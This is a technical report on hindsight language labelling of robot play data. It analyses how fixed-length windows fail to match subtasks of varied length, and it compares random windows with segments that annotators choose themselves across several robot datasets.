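# Window-length mismatch in hindsight language labels for robot play data

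## Robot play data and descriptions added afterwards

Robot play data are long recordings of a person steering a robot by remote control (teleoperation) without an assigned task. Researchers use them to train robots to obey written commands such as "open the drawer". They cut the recordings into short pieces, label some of the pieces with a sentence stating what the robot did, and train on that sentence as though someone had given it as a command beforehand. The procedure described below cuts the recordings by length alone, so a piece may contain half of an action, or the end of one action and the start of the next. The sentence then fits the motion badly, a problem called window-length mismatch.

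In imitation learning, a neural network called the policy learns to choose a robot's next action from recordings of a person controlling the robot. Supervised training adjusts the network's parameters so that, given what the robot observed at each moment, the action the person took becomes more probable.

### Play data

Imitation learning usually uses demonstrations, each showing one task from a prepared starting position to completion. For *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) collected 100 demonstrations for each of 18 tasks, about an hour and a half of recording in total. They also collected play data, in which an operator used virtual-reality equipment to control a simulated arm and gripper in front of a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, and did whatever they were curious to try. Lynch and colleagues insist that play is not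 random motion, because the operator always has some outcome in mind (a ball in a cup, say), picks one of several ways to achieve it, and carries it out. The log contains only observations and actions, recorded as thirty pairs a second, and does not include the operator's intention.

Play takes less work to collect than demonstrations because nobody has to reset the scene between attempts, mark where a task begins and ends, or label it. It also reaches a wider variety of states. To measure this, Lynch and colleagues divided the positions of the block, door, drawer and buttons into bins and counted the distinct combinations that each kind of recording reached. For equal recording time, play reached 4.2 times as many as the 18 sets of demonstrations and 14.4 times as many as random actions. The count measures variety, not skill, and they acknowledge that play contains misses and inefficient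 movements. They consider some of these useful, since an operator who drops a block and picks it up again has recorded how to recover.

The same freedom leaves play without task boundaries. In one sequence that Lynch and colleagues reproduce, the operator picks up the block, pushes it around, uses it to shove the door to the left, drops it inside the cabinet and finally drops it off the table. A viewer can divide this into subtasks, each an action that a person would ask for in a single command, but the exact frames where one subtask ends and the next begins are harder to identify. Shoving the door also carries the block along, and the operator never paused to mark a change of purpose.

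Researchers still record play data. Kang, Park and colleagues at Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, describe play as unstructured and unsegmented, and use a large body of it to give a policy general motor habits before any training on specific tasks. They use no language at that stage. He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, start from minutes of goal-free human control of a robotic hand and train a policy that then plays by itself for hours. Neither group needs to know where one subtask ends and another starts, but this becomes necessary once the robot has to follow instructions.

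### Goals taken from the recording itself

A policy that takes orders needs a goal as an extra input, and so every training example needs one too. Play comes with none. The solution that Lynch and colleagues adopted is to look at where the robot ended up and treat that as what the operator was trying to reach. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, set the procedure out as an explicit algorithm:

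1. Choose a lower and an upper bound on window length, counted in frames. A window is a run of consecutive frames cut out by a rule about length, whatever the robot is doing.
2. Take a recording and begin with the shortest permitted length.
3. Place a window of that length at the first frame. Copy the observations and actions inside it, and store its last frame alongside them as the goal image.
4. Move the window forward by one frame and do the same again, until it reaches the end of the recording.
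5. Lengthen the window by one frame and start over, until the length reaches the upper bound.

The output is a large set of pairs, each consisting of a short stretch of behaviour and a picture of its result. Training then maximises, on average over all these windows, the quantity

Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, s_g)

where the sum runs over the frames t of the window, s_t is what the robot observed at frame t, a_t is the action the operator took there, s_g is the goal image, and π is the probability that the policy assigns to that action. Suppose that a window begins with the gripper in mid-air and ends with it touching the drawer handle. The policy learns that, from that start and with a picture of a touched handle as the goal, these were the right movements. A window starting ten frames later may end with the drawer slightly open, and the policy learns from much the same motion how to reach that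 instead. (Lynch and colleagues had drawn window lengths at random between the two bounds where Lynch and Sermanet enumerate them, and had divided the sum by the window's length. The idea is the same.)

Goal images need no annotator because each goal is a frame already in the recording. The robot can reach that frame from the first frame of the window, since it did so in the recording. This holds wherever the window starts and ends. If the window ends when the drawer is halfway out, the goal image shows a drawer halfway out, and the actions in the window correctly demonstrate how to get it there. So for goal images, the length rule can be arbitrary without producing a false example.

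Relabelling of this kind has other weaknesses that do not come from where the windows were cut. Different motions may connect the same first and last frames, so the policy is trained on conflicting actions for the same goal. Lynch and colleagues addressed this by adding a learned variable that represents the particular way of reaching the goal. A final frame also cannot express manner, as in "open the drawer slowly". And a policy trained only by imitation on achieved outcomes may be imprecise. In He and colleagues' test of pushing a T-shaped block to a target position, such a policy succeeded in 74% of trials at the looser of two accuracy thresholds, against 98% for their own method, which predicts the results of candidate actions before choosing one.

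The greater practical problem with goal images is that the user must supply a picture of the finished result. This is easy in a simulator, but in a kitchen the user would have to arrange the scene as desired, photograph it and then undo the arrangement so that the robot could do it again. A sentence is far more convenient. Any recorded frame can serve as a goal image, but a recording of images and joint positions contains no sentences, so somebody has to look at it and write one. As Lynch and Sermanet put it, the space of goals is then no longer the same as the space of observations.

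### Sentences for random windows

Lynch and Sermanet therefore added a second procedure. It draws a random window from those produced by the relabelling step and sets aside the goal image. A person watches the clip and types the instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last. The procedure stores the window and instruction as a pair in a new dataset, then repeats until it has a chosen number of pairs, far fewer than the available windows. The annotators had no special training and used their own words.

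A sentence written after the robot has acted is a description, but training uses it as an instruction, as if the operator had it in mind and carried it out. The algorithm requires an instruction that makes the recorded motion optimal, and the person writing the sentence is supposed to supply it. This assumes that every window has such an instruction and that an ordinary viewer would think of it, but drawing windows at random doesn't ensure either.

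A person no longer has to write the descriptions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and produces text, generates a description of what a robot did accomplish in a failed attempt at another task. The robot then trains on the accomplished task instead. The paper also warns that a model will usually produce a description even when the robot moved only by accident, and that the description may have little to do with the scene. The same problem applies to play data. Generating descriptions automatically removes most of the labour, but a fluent description is not evidence that the clip contained a complete action.

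### Training on both kinds of goal

Human sentences are slow to collect, and a policy trained only on a few thousand short clips would have little data for learning motor control. Lynch and Sermanet addressed this with multicontext imitation learning (MCIL), which trains one policy on both goal images and descriptions. Each kind of goal has its own encoder, a network that converts the goal into a list of numbers z. Both encoders map to the same space (32 numbers in their implementation), and the policy receives z with no indication of whether it came from an image or a description.

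At each training step the computer draws a batch of windows with goal images and a batch of windows with descriptions, encodes the goals and computes for both batches the same kind of sum as before, with z in place of the goal image:

Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, z)

It then averages the gradients from the two batches and updates the policy and both encoders at once. The policy learns to move an arm mostly from the goal images, which need no human labeling. The descriptions have the narrower role of teaching the sentence encoder which region of the goal space a command belongs to. After training, the user types sentences, so the image encoder is no longer needed. The resulting policy followed written instructions about as reliably as the earlier kind of policy followed goal images.

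Each kind of goal contributes one batch to every update, so the descriptions as a group weigh as much as the goal images as a group, however few descriptions there are. If the batches are equal in size and there are a thousand times as many windows as descriptions, each described window comes up about a thousand times as often as a window without one. The many correct goal images therefore do little to dilute a description that misstates what happened in its clip. That description is also one of the few sources from which the policy learns what words mean, and the goal images cannot correct the error because they contain no words.

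### The size of the dataset and the length of its windows

Lynch and Sermanet reused the play recordings from 2019, about 7 hours. Relabelling turned these into about 10 million windows, and annotators described 10,000 of them.

The recording yields so many windows because they overlap. Seven hours at 30 frames a second is about 756,000 frames. Lynch and Sermanet list window bounds of 16 and 32 frames, which allows 17 different lengths. A window of each length starting at every frame would give nearly 13 million windows, the same order of magnitude as the figure they report, and a typical frame would belong to some 400 of them. Lynch and Sermanet say that less than 1% of the data needed language, and by number of windows the share is about 0.1%. By running time the share is much larger, because 10,000 labelled windows with an average length of 24 frames amount to 2.2 hours of video, though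 some of that footage is counted more than once.

Lynch and Sermanet report two window lengths that barely overlap. At 30 frames a second, 16 to 32 frames last 0.5 to 1.1 seconds, but Lynch and Sermanet also describe the 10 million windows as spanning 1 to 2 seconds each. The conference version of the paper (Lynch and Sermanet, 2021) again gives 1 to 2 seconds for the clips that annotators watched. The conversion from frames to seconds is consistent with the earlier work, in which Lynch and colleagues say that a policy renewing its plan every 32 frames does so roughly once a second. The number of windows also fits the shorter range better, because lengths of 30 to 60 frames would have given about 23 million by the same count. Neither point establishes how long the annotators' clips were, so it is safer to cite both figures when relying on the window length in this dataset.

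By either figure, the windows are short compared with the actions people want from the robot. The 1,800 demonstrations of 2019 lasted 3 seconds on average, and a window of 32 frames is about a third as long. Those demonstrations came from the same simulated desk and covered the same 18 tasks that Lynch and Sermanet later used as test instructions. The comparison is rough because operators may work faster or slower at play than when giving a demonstration, but it casts doubt on whether a typical window could hold a typical subtask from beginning to end.

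Descriptions added afterwards don't have to be attached to windows of a set length. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) also add sentences to long recordings after the fact, though their operators, unlike those in play, have a task, and a second person keeps disturbing the scene. They attach each sentence to a segment, a run of frames meant to start and end with a subtask such as packing a sugar box into a tray. A person or a program must first find where each subtask starts and ends, which is work that collecting play data was supposed to avoid.

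Lynch and Sermanet avoided that work by having people describe windows made for goal images. They first set bounds on window length, and a computer cuts every window those bounds permit. A person then watches one of the clips and tries to say what the robot was doing, so the length is fixed before anyone knows what the window contains.

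## The ways a window can miss a subtask, and how often each occurs

Suppose an operator presses a button, opens a drawer and picks up a block during play, spending 48 frames on each action (1.6 seconds at 30 frames a second). The button press is frames 1 to 48, the drawer opening is frames 49 to 96 and the block pickup is frames 97 to 144. This stretch has two boundaries where one subtask ends and the next begins. A window can overlap the drawer subtask in any of the following ways.

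| Case | Example | What the clip shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | frames 49–96 | The hand travels to the handle, grasps it and pulls the drawer open |
| Missing start | frames 65–96 | The hand is already on the handle and the drawer slides open |
| Missing end | frames 49–80 | The hand reaches the handle and begins to pull |
| Middle only | frames 57–88 | The hand closes on the handle and the drawer moves part of the way |
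| Straddling two subtasks | frames 33–64 | The hand lets go of the button and travels to the handle |
| One whole subtask plus scraps | frames 41–104 | The end of the press, the whole opening, the first movement towards the block |
| No describable action | anywhere | The arm hovers or drifts |

A partial window holds only part of a single subtask, missing its start, its end or both. A straddling window crosses at least one boundary between subtasks, so it holds frames from two or more. Strictly, this definition also covers a window that holds one whole subtask and small parts of its neighbours. The table lists such windows separately because "open the drawer" is a true but loose description of frames 41 to 104, whereas no single command describes frames 33 to 64.

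A missing end is easier to notice than a missing start. If a clip of a drawer being opened stops early, the drawer is still mostly shut, and a careful viewer can only report a reach or a pull. Similarly, such a viewer would write "reach for the green button", one of the sentences Lynch and Sermanet reproduce, for a clip that stopped before the press. If the drawer clip starts late, the drawer still ends up open, so "open the drawer" looks like a good description even though the reach and the grasp happened before the first frame.

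Some clips also contain no describable action. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) took 3,000 episodes of 50 time steps each from a robot arm learning by trial and error at a desk. It collected two descriptions of each episode from online workers, then dropped the episodes in which the workers saw the robot do nothing or could not tell what it was doing. That left 1,600, a loss of 47%. In the paper's simulated data, which came from random actions, about 20% of episodes completed no task. Nobody was steering either robot, as a person does in play, so play should contain fewer such clips and these figures are better taken as a warning than as an estimate. But even in purposeful play, a short window can land on a moment of drift, and Lynch and Sermanet's sentences include "do nothing."

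### The odds when all subtasks are equally long

A simple model, developed for this report rather than taken from the cited works, gives a rough idea of how often the other cases occur. In the model, subtasks of equal length L follow one another without gaps, and a window of length w starts at a uniformly random frame. The formulas treat time as continuous. Counting whole frames would change each share by at most 1/L, or about two percentage points when L is 48.

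Take first a window shorter than a subtask. To stay inside one subtask it must start within the first L − w frames of it, so

share of windows inside one subtask = (L − w)/L

share of windows that straddle a boundary = w/L

and no window holds a whole subtask. If w lies between L and 2L, practically every window crosses a boundary. It holds a whole subtask only if it meets its first boundary early enough to leave L frames after it, which gives

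share of windows that hold a whole subtask = (w − L)/L

When L is 48 frames, as in the example, and w is 32, one third of the windows are partial and two thirds straddle. The larger piece in a straddling window averages 24 frames, so even someone who ignored the smaller piece would see only half a subtask on average.

Those shares count a window as straddling two subtasks even if only one of its frames comes from the second. A looser rule counts a window's start or end as correct if it falls within 4 frames of a true boundary, about an eighth of a second. Under that rule, one window in six starts correctly but cuts off the subtask's end, one in six ends correctly but cuts off the start, and one in six shows only the middle. The remaining half straddle two subtasks.

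Even when the window is exactly as long as the subtask, most windows are misaligned. At w = 48, a window that starts 10 frames late also ends 10 frames late, and only one window in six (8/48) has both ends within 4 frames of the true boundaries. The other five contain the end of one subtask and the beginning of the next.

Longer windows are more likely to contain a whole subtask, but they also include frames from neighbouring subtasks. At w = 64, one third of the windows contain a whole subtask, always with 16 extra frames from its neighbours. The rest contain parts of two subtasks and neither in full, although the larger part now averages 40 of the subtask's 48 frames. At w = 96, almost every window contains a whole subtask, but half of the window's frames belong to other subtasks.

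The model can also use lengths from a real dataset. If windows average 24 frames, as in Lynch and Sermanet, and subtasks last 3 seconds, like the demonstrations in Lynch and colleagues, 27% of windows straddle a boundary and 73% are partial. With windows of 1 to 2 seconds, the split would be about even. A subtask as short as a button press might still fit entirely within a window.

### Why no single length suits subtasks of varied length

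Subtasks vary in length. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added segment labels to a large pool of existing robot recordings, and its 6.88 million segments average just under 9 seconds. In its accompanying benchmark, 12% of the actions in short recordings and 22% of those in long ones take less than 2 seconds. These are recordings of assigned tasks, so the absolute figures may not carry over to play, but there is no reason to expect subtask lengths to vary less in play.

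In the model, variation matters because a window can only match a subtask of nearly its own length. If both ends must fall within e frames of the true boundaries, the share of windows that qualify is

(2e − |w − L|)/L

and it reaches zero once the two lengths differ by 2e. With a tolerance of 4 frames, a 48-frame window can match subtasks of between 40 and 56 frames and nothing outside that range.

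If a recording alternates between 32-frame subtasks, such as button presses, and 64-frame subtasks, such as drawer openings, the average length is still 48 frames. The first four columns of shares below add up to one. The last column gives the share of windows with both ends within 4 frames of a subtask's true boundaries, which are also counted in the first four columns.

| Window length | Inside one subtask | Parts of two, neither whole | A whole short subtask plus scraps | A whole long subtask plus scraps | Both ends within 4 frames |
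|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 (short only) |
| 48 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 (long only) |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A window set to the average subtask length never matches either subtask exactly. A 32-frame window sometimes matches a button press but can never hold a whole drawer opening. A 64-frame window sometimes matches a drawer opening, but one that holds a whole button press also includes 32 frames of other activity. Whole drawer openings become common only in 96-frame windows, and at that length a window that holds a whole button press is two-thirds other activity.

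The errors also affect long and short subtasks differently. Long subtasks make up half of the actions but two-thirds of the frames, so a random start lands in a long subtask twice as often as in a short one. At w = 32, every partial window shows a drawer opening, because a press is too short to contain a window. The press appears almost entirely in straddling windows, together with neighbouring subtasks.

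Hoepner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation*, raise the same difficulty against a natural remedy, which is to cut a generous window and train a program to trim it down to the one instruction inside. This assumes a window size that usually catches exactly one instruction from start to end. In a run of 64-frame subtasks, a window needs about 128 frames to be sure of holding a whole one. In a run of 32-frame subtasks, the same window holds at least three. One of their two test environments, a grid world called BabyAI, has recordings of ten tasks in a row that last anywhere from 11 to 71 steps, so the average task takes about one step in some recordings and seven in others. (How such variation affects a trained policy is a separate question, which they also tested.)

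Drawing the window length at random does not solve the problem. Hoepner and colleagues' simplest method draws it uniformly between the lengths of the shortest and longest labelled segments, which are 32 and 64 frames in the simulated robot benchmark CALVIN. This occasionally gives the right length, but seldom together with the right start. Even if every subtask lasted exactly 48 frames, only about one window in 24 would have both ends within 4 frames of the true boundaries, compared with about one in six for a fixed length of 48.

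Researchers who recognise human activities from body-worn sensors met this problem earlier, because they also cut a continuous signal into windows and give each window one label. *Efficient Dense Labeling of Human Activity Sequences from Wearables* (2017) illustrates a window that covers lying, getting up, sitting and "sit to stand" but gets only the last label. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Approach for Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition and Segmentation* (2023) compared several fixed lengths. The best length varied with the dataset, because activities differ in duration, and also with the recognition method. According to *Online Human Activity Recognition Employing Hierarchical Hidden Markov Models* (2019), even two instances of the same activity can need different window lengths, so choosing one length for each activity is not enough.

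### Pauses, overlaps and disputed boundaries

The model leaves out pauses, and these can help or hurt. Suppose that the operator rests for 16 frames between subtasks of 48. A quarter of all 64-frame windows then hold one whole subtask and no frame of any other, because their remaining frames show only a resting arm. Without the pauses, every 64-frame window would include frames from more than one subtask. But a pause longer than the window produces clips in which nothing happens. *MolmoAct2* (2026) removes idle stretches before training on DROID, a large collection of remotely controlled demonstrations, and keeps only continuous movement of at least one second. The same filter applied to play data would remove the empty clips, but also the gaps that separate neighbouring subtasks.

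Subtasks can also overlap. In BabyAI, an agent on its way to a red key may reach a yellow ball and complete "go to the yellow ball" while the recorded instruction is still about the key. Overlap is routine when a robot has two arms. *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026) gives the left arm, the right arm and the robot's body separate timelines of descriptions. A window that fits the left arm's action may cut the right arm's action in half, so the window falls under a different one of the seven cases for each arm.

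The most serious omission is that L depends on what people count as one subtask. *Innata-0* (2026) divides subtasks by goal, so reaching for a piece of bread, grasping it and lifting it form one subtask, and placing it on a plate forms the next. Failed grasps before a successful one do not start a new subtask. Wei and colleagues start a new segment only when the dominant skill changes, and they merge repositioning of the arm into a neighbouring segment. *RoboQuest* (2026) has two levels, with stages of 10 to 50 seconds that contain subtasks of about 10 seconds. In *Interactive Language* (2022), annotators marked "short" and "medium" actions and decided for themselves what those words meant.

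Average segment lengths differ accordingly. They are about 5.5 seconds in *AIRoA-0* (2026), 12 in *FineART* (2026), and around 17 in two of the older collections that Wei and colleagues list. Different tasks and robots must account for part of this spread. Annotation conventions also contribute, since Wei and colleagues found annotations in one collection that put several rounds of picking and placing into a single segment. In the model, a 32-frame window straddles a boundary two-thirds of the time if subtasks last 48 frames, a fifth of the time if they last 5.5 seconds, and about 6% of the time if they last 17. The share of straddling windows is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how subtasks were defined.

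People who agree on what action a video shows can still disagree about when it starts and ends. *Trespassing the Boundaries* (Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues, 2017) studied first-person videos of people handling objects. Some annotations of opening a door included the hand's approach, while others began with the hand on the handle. In the drawer example, the window from frame 65 to 96 misses the start of the subtask if the approach counts as part of it, and otherwise fits exactly. When five annotators marked the start and end of an action knowing only its name, their segments overlapped by 0.63 on average (the frames two segments share, divided by the frames that either covers). Explicit rules about the phases of an action raised this to 0.83. *ENIGMA-360* (2026), a set of videos of industrial work, reports 0.90 between annotators who followed the same guidelines, compared with 0.60 to 0.75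 in standard action datasets.

For two 48-frame segments, an overlap of 0.63 corresponds to a shift of about 11 frames, 0.83 to between 4 and 5, and 0.90 to between 2 and 3. The 4-frame tolerance used above is therefore close to what people achieve with written rules, and much stricter than what they achieve without them. If 11 frames is the fairer standard, the share of 48-frame windows that fit rises from one in six to 46%, but more than half are still in the wrong place.

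## What annotators write about random clips, and what changes when they choose the ends

The annotators who described the 10,000 random windows from 2020 used a simple web page, which Lynch and Sermanet document in an appendix. The page played a clip of 1 to 2 seconds in a loop. It also showed the clip's first and last frames, since a loop can make it hard to tell where a motion begins. The page had one text box and one question: "How do I go from start to finish?"

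Lynch and Sermanet had tried giving annotators several text boxes per clip to get more varied wording. They found that people struggled to describe a simple motion in several ways, and that the budget was better spent on one sentence each for more clips. They also wanted sentences with no more detail than a household command, so they preferred "open the drawer" to a description of where the fingers go.

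They knew that several things can happen in one clip, as in "close the drawer then reach for the object". They told annotators to describe only the main actions, and to think of what they would say to another person in the same scene to get a similar video. These instructions can conflict, because getting a similar video requires mentioning the reach, which an annotator describing only the main action would leave out.

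The earlier clip, frames 41 to 104, shows a whole drawer opening and parts of the actions before and after it. "Open the drawer" follows the rule, but the 16 extra frames stay in the training example. The last eight, in which the hand sets off for the block, then count as a demonstration of opening a drawer. A compound description would cover those frames, but few people would give it as a command. Lynch and Sermanet's procedure has no step for annotators to trim or reject a clip, so the rule shortens the description without changing the window.

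### What people wrote

Lynch and Sermanet print 31 descriptions drawn at random from their training set. They don't categorize the descriptions, but most fit easily into one of four groups.

| What the description names | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One action on an object | 12 | "open the drawer"; "rotate the block 90 degrees to the right" |
| More than one action | 12 | "drop the object on the table and reach for the door handle"; "press the red button and then release it" |
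| A movement of the hand only | 6 | "reach for the green button"; "slightly close your hand" |
| No action | 1 | "do nothing." |

If every "and" or "then" that joins two verbs counts, 39% of the sample are compound descriptions. Many of these do not indicate a straddling window, though. Pressing a button and releasing it is a single subtask, and so, for most purposes, is grasping a block and dropping it on the table. Only four of the twelve compound descriptions clearly join actions that a person would ask for separately, such as one in which the robot moves the door, drops an object and then turns it. Counting only those four gives 13%, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 29%.

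Annotators join verbs even when a clip starts and ends in the right places. They wrote the test instructions in the same way, but about complete demonstrations of single tasks, and those instructions include "open the drawer and let go" and "grasp the object and lift it up".

A window can be badly cut even if its description has only one verb. Annotators leave out minor actions when they follow the rule about main actions, and a missing start is easy to overlook. The twelve tidy descriptions in the first row may therefore include some of the worst matches.

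The six descriptions of hand movements are probably accurate labels for clips that contain only part of an action, and such sentences can also be useful commands. Lynch and Sermanet want people to be able to guide the robot with remarks like "move your hand back slightly", and they show an operator using language to free a stuck arm. The robot can learn a small command correctly from a partial window with an accurate description, but the annotator has spent effort on a command that users need less often than "press the green button".

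"Do nothing" is also accurate, but people rarely need to give a robot that instruction. One case in 31 is too few to estimate how common such clips were.

### Letting annotators choose the ends

In *Interactive Language*, Lynch and a larger team at Google stopped using random windows for two reasons. A random window may not contain a "usefully describable" action, and researchers must choose the window length in advance even though the results are sensitive to it. The sample above illustrates the first objection, and the arithmetic of varied subtask lengths supports the second, but the paper doesn't test different window lengths.

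Its recordings resemble play because the operators could ignore their prompts, which were loose ones such as "make a square shape out of the blocks". They worked for about ten minutes at a time without resetting the scene or marking where any action began. Ten operators steered four robot arms, each of which used a rod to push eight plastic blocks around a board. They produced about 16,400 training recordings, totaling about 2,700 hours.

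An annotator watched a whole recording and picked out 24 coherent behaviours, 12 short and 12 of medium length. For each one, the annotator marked the first and last frame and wrote a command that would produce it. The team called this event-selectable hindsight relabeling, and then compared the resulting sentences with those written about random windows, on a subset of the training data, and with the commands people gave the robot at test time.

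| Share of sentences that | Random windows | Chosen ends | Real test commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| name more than one action | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |
| are directed at an object or place | 47% | 83% | 84% |
| involve contact | 86% | 91% | 89% |

Compound descriptions almost disappear, as expected if annotators cut at the boundaries. The larger change is in the second row, probably because of partial windows. If a clip ends before the block arrives, the annotator can write "push the red star upwards" but not where the star was going. The paper does not test this explanation, and annotators who pick their own behaviours may also prefer those with an obvious destination. Contact hardly changes, presumably because the arm pushes blocks so often that it is touching one in most clips, however they are cut.

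Annotators still describe movements of the arm alone when they choose the ends of the clips. None of the paper's 20 example sentences from the new procedure joins two actions, but two describe only an arm movement, such as "move your arm near the bottom center". The test commands include "point your arm at the blue triangle", so people do ask for such movements.

### What the new procedure cost

The team employed 64 annotators, 16 per robot, and annotation was still the bottleneck. By the time of training, the annotators had described 299,000 segments averaging 5.8 seconds. That comes to 488 hours, or 18% of the recorded time.

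The paper treats the other 82% as a backlog, but the quota of 24 behaviours explains much of it. At 5.8 seconds each, 24 segments cover 139 seconds, or 23% of a 9.9-minute recording, so one complete pass over every recording would still have left more than three quarters of the time undescribed. Some of that time surely contained good subtasks that did not fit within the quota.

The paper does not report how long annotators spent. An annotator who watches ten minutes of video to write 24 sentences sees at least 25 seconds of footage per sentence. The clip on the 2020 page lasted 1 to 2 seconds, though annotators may have let it loop many times.

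The published dataset, Language-Table, contains 414,798 described segments from the real robots and 181,020 from a simulated version of the board. The simulated recordings average only 37 seconds but yielded nearly 22 segments each, so unless segments overlap, their average length is less than 1.7 seconds. Overlap isn't necessarily harmful, since a medium action can contain a short one. But a fixed quota may also lead annotators to mark fragments of movement they would otherwise have skipped, which would reintroduce partial segments.

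### Better sentences, but no comparison of policies

The comparison covers only the annotators' sentences. *Interactive Language* never trains a policy on random windows, so it cannot show how much choosing the ends improved the robot's behaviour. Its experiments vary the network design, the amount of data, the batch size and whether the team adapted the text encoder to its own sentences, but they all use segments with chosen ends.

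The policy had an estimated success rate of 93.5% over 87,000 distinct instructions, based on ten trials each of 20 instructions drawn at random. Comparing that figure with the 2020 results can't measure the effect of letting annotators choose the ends of clips, because the new policy also had thirty times as many descriptions, a different network, a different robot and a different task, pushing blocks. The team also drew the 20 instructions from the annotators' own sentences, so the test commands matched the training descriptions by design.

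Some evidence suggests that random windows did not do serious damage. In Lynch and Sermanet's tests, the policy that followed sentences completed 68.6% of single tasks, and one that followed goal images completed 66.4%. A goal image always matches the end of its window, so if bad descriptions had seriously hurt the sentence policy, it should have scored lower than the image policy. But sentences and images differ in other ways, and some other advantage of language could have hidden a loss from poorly cut windows.

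The table is incomplete even as a comparison of sentences. The paper does not give the length of the random windows, which should affect the share of compound descriptions. It also omits the number of sentences compared and the rules for sorting them. The choice of rule could matter a good deal, because the 16% figure lies between the strict and loose counts for the 2020 sample.

More important, the table measures how closely training sentences resemble test commands, not how well they match the motion they are paired with. An annotator could write "push the blue cube to the corner" and mark the start a second late, and the sentence would still pass every test in the table. The comparison is good evidence that random windows produce odd commands, but only indirect evidence of how many frames in those windows belong to the named action.

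A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same recordings, once with random windows and once with chosen segments, and give both policies the same test commands. The experimenters would also have to decide whether to match the number of sentences or the annotators' hours, because annotators take longer when they have to mark the ends themselves.

### From chosen highlights to whole recordings

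*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the procedure and applied it to recordings of people using a phone. Raters picked out at least three short sequences per recording, each around two to five frames long, and described them. They had to name the result of an action, as in "disable airplane mode", not "tap airplane mode". Yet one published example is "Close the pop-up then add first item to cart", which shows that annotators who choose the ends of a clip can still include two actions in it.

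In recent robot datasets, annotators more often divide the whole recording. In *METIS* (2025), they split each demonstration video into intervals with no gaps between them and give each interval a short description of the action, the hand and the object. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does the same for robot demonstrations. A recording of its button-pressing task has eight segments, including the arm's return to its resting position.

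Dividing a recording into segments without gaps removes the selection that quotas introduce, but every awkward moment must then belong to a segment. *RoboInter* (2026), in which people mark segments in two large collections of robot videos, merges repositioning and empty approaches into the neighbouring segment. It also marks the first and last frames that show movement, because the raw recordings often contain brief pauses. In play data, the merging rule would add the hand's movement between the button and the drawer to either the press or the opening, and that choice would determine which frames the policy sees under each command.

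How much behaviour counts as one subtask matters as much as who sets the ends. In *HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people marked the boundaries of 6,416 subtasks in 38.6 hours of a robot helping someone around a room, and a language model then wrote the descriptions without moving the boundaries. In one 33-second manipulation segment, the robot lowers its torso, takes a stapler with the left gripper and a roll of tape with the right, draws both arms back and straightens up. The segment's boundaries follow the dataset's rules, but its description is still compound. *Interactive Language* may therefore have almost no compound descriptions partly because it asked annotators for short and medium behaviours, and not only because they could choose the ends.

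In *WGO Bench*, a test set of 100 hand-annotated videos with 743 segments, a new segment should generally correspond to a visible change, such as picking up an object or opening a container, and not to a small adjustment of pose. Segment lengths therefore vary widely. In a video of someone drawing a beach, picking up the pencil takes 1.3 seconds and the next segment lasts about 20 seconds.

These robot datasets mostly record assigned tasks or spoken requests, so an annotator knows what the operator was trying to do. Language-Table is closer to play, where the annotator has to guess the operator's goal from the video.

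Marking every boundary takes less money and time than it once seemed to. Wei and colleagues put the cost at about 100 dollars per hour of video when a model drafts the segments and people correct them. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports that a person needs 37 seconds to annotate a five-subtask crate-stacking recording from scratch, and 15 seconds to correct a machine's proposals.

At Wei and colleagues' rate, the seven hours of play from 2019 would cost 700 dollars to annotate. That is probably too low, because their dataset averages about 400 segments an hour, whereas play with 3-second subtasks would have 1,200. Tripling the estimate gives about 2,000 dollars for some 8,400 segments, not far short of the 10,000 random clips that Lynch and Sermanet had annotators describe. For a dataset of that size, money is no longer a strong reason to cut at random. Annotating the 2,700 hours behind *Interactive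 Language* would cost at least 270,000 dollars.

### How far people agree on the ends

*Interactive Language* does not report having two annotators mark the same recording, so we don't know how closely they would have agreed on the ends or whether they would have picked the same 24 behaviours. Later datasets often use checks that would not reveal such disagreement. *Beyond Linear Decodability*, for example, uses a program to look for gaps, overlaps and missing segments, which would not detect a boundary placed half a second late.

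Showing people a finished division is also an easier test than checking whether they agree on where to cut, because a reviewer may accept a cut that they probably would not have put in the same place. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, reviewers accepted 90.5% of the machine-made time divisions that they could judge, but only 78.7% of the descriptions of what the arms were doing.

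For robot videos, *RoboGaze* (2026) comes closest to properly measuring how well annotators agree on where an event starts and ends. It had 914 clips annotated twice for failures. The clips came from world models, networks that generate video of what a robot would do. Where both annotators had marked the same failure, their time spans overlapped by 0.61 on average, with 0.64 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.50 for clips of more than 80 seconds. They agreed much better on whether a clip contained a failure at all. A failure may well have vaguer ends than a drawer opening, so the absolute numbers may not carry over to ordinary actions. The decline with length is a concern for any procedure that has annotators work through ten minutes of video.

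People are much more precise about physical contact. For *RoboInF* (2026), one annotator repeated part of the labeling at least a day later without seeing the first round. The times of 24 contact events differed by 0.052 seconds on average, less than two frames at 30 frames a second. Two different people would probably differ by more. In *ENIGMA-360*, six annotators rechecked 318 frames showing contact or release, including badly obscured ones, and agreed with the original labels 89% of the time.

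Annotators can repeatedly identify the frame where contact occurs, but that doesn't settle whether the reach before it belongs to the subtask. Wei and colleagues measured how inconsistent division of a task affects the results when a program copies human annotations onto other recordings of the same task. When the human examples divided the task in the same way, 87.6% of the copied segments passed inspection and 80.5% of recordings were entirely correct. When the examples differed, the figures fell to 79.5% and 57.4%. Some examples differed because the robot did the task differently, so annotators' habits account for only part of the drop.

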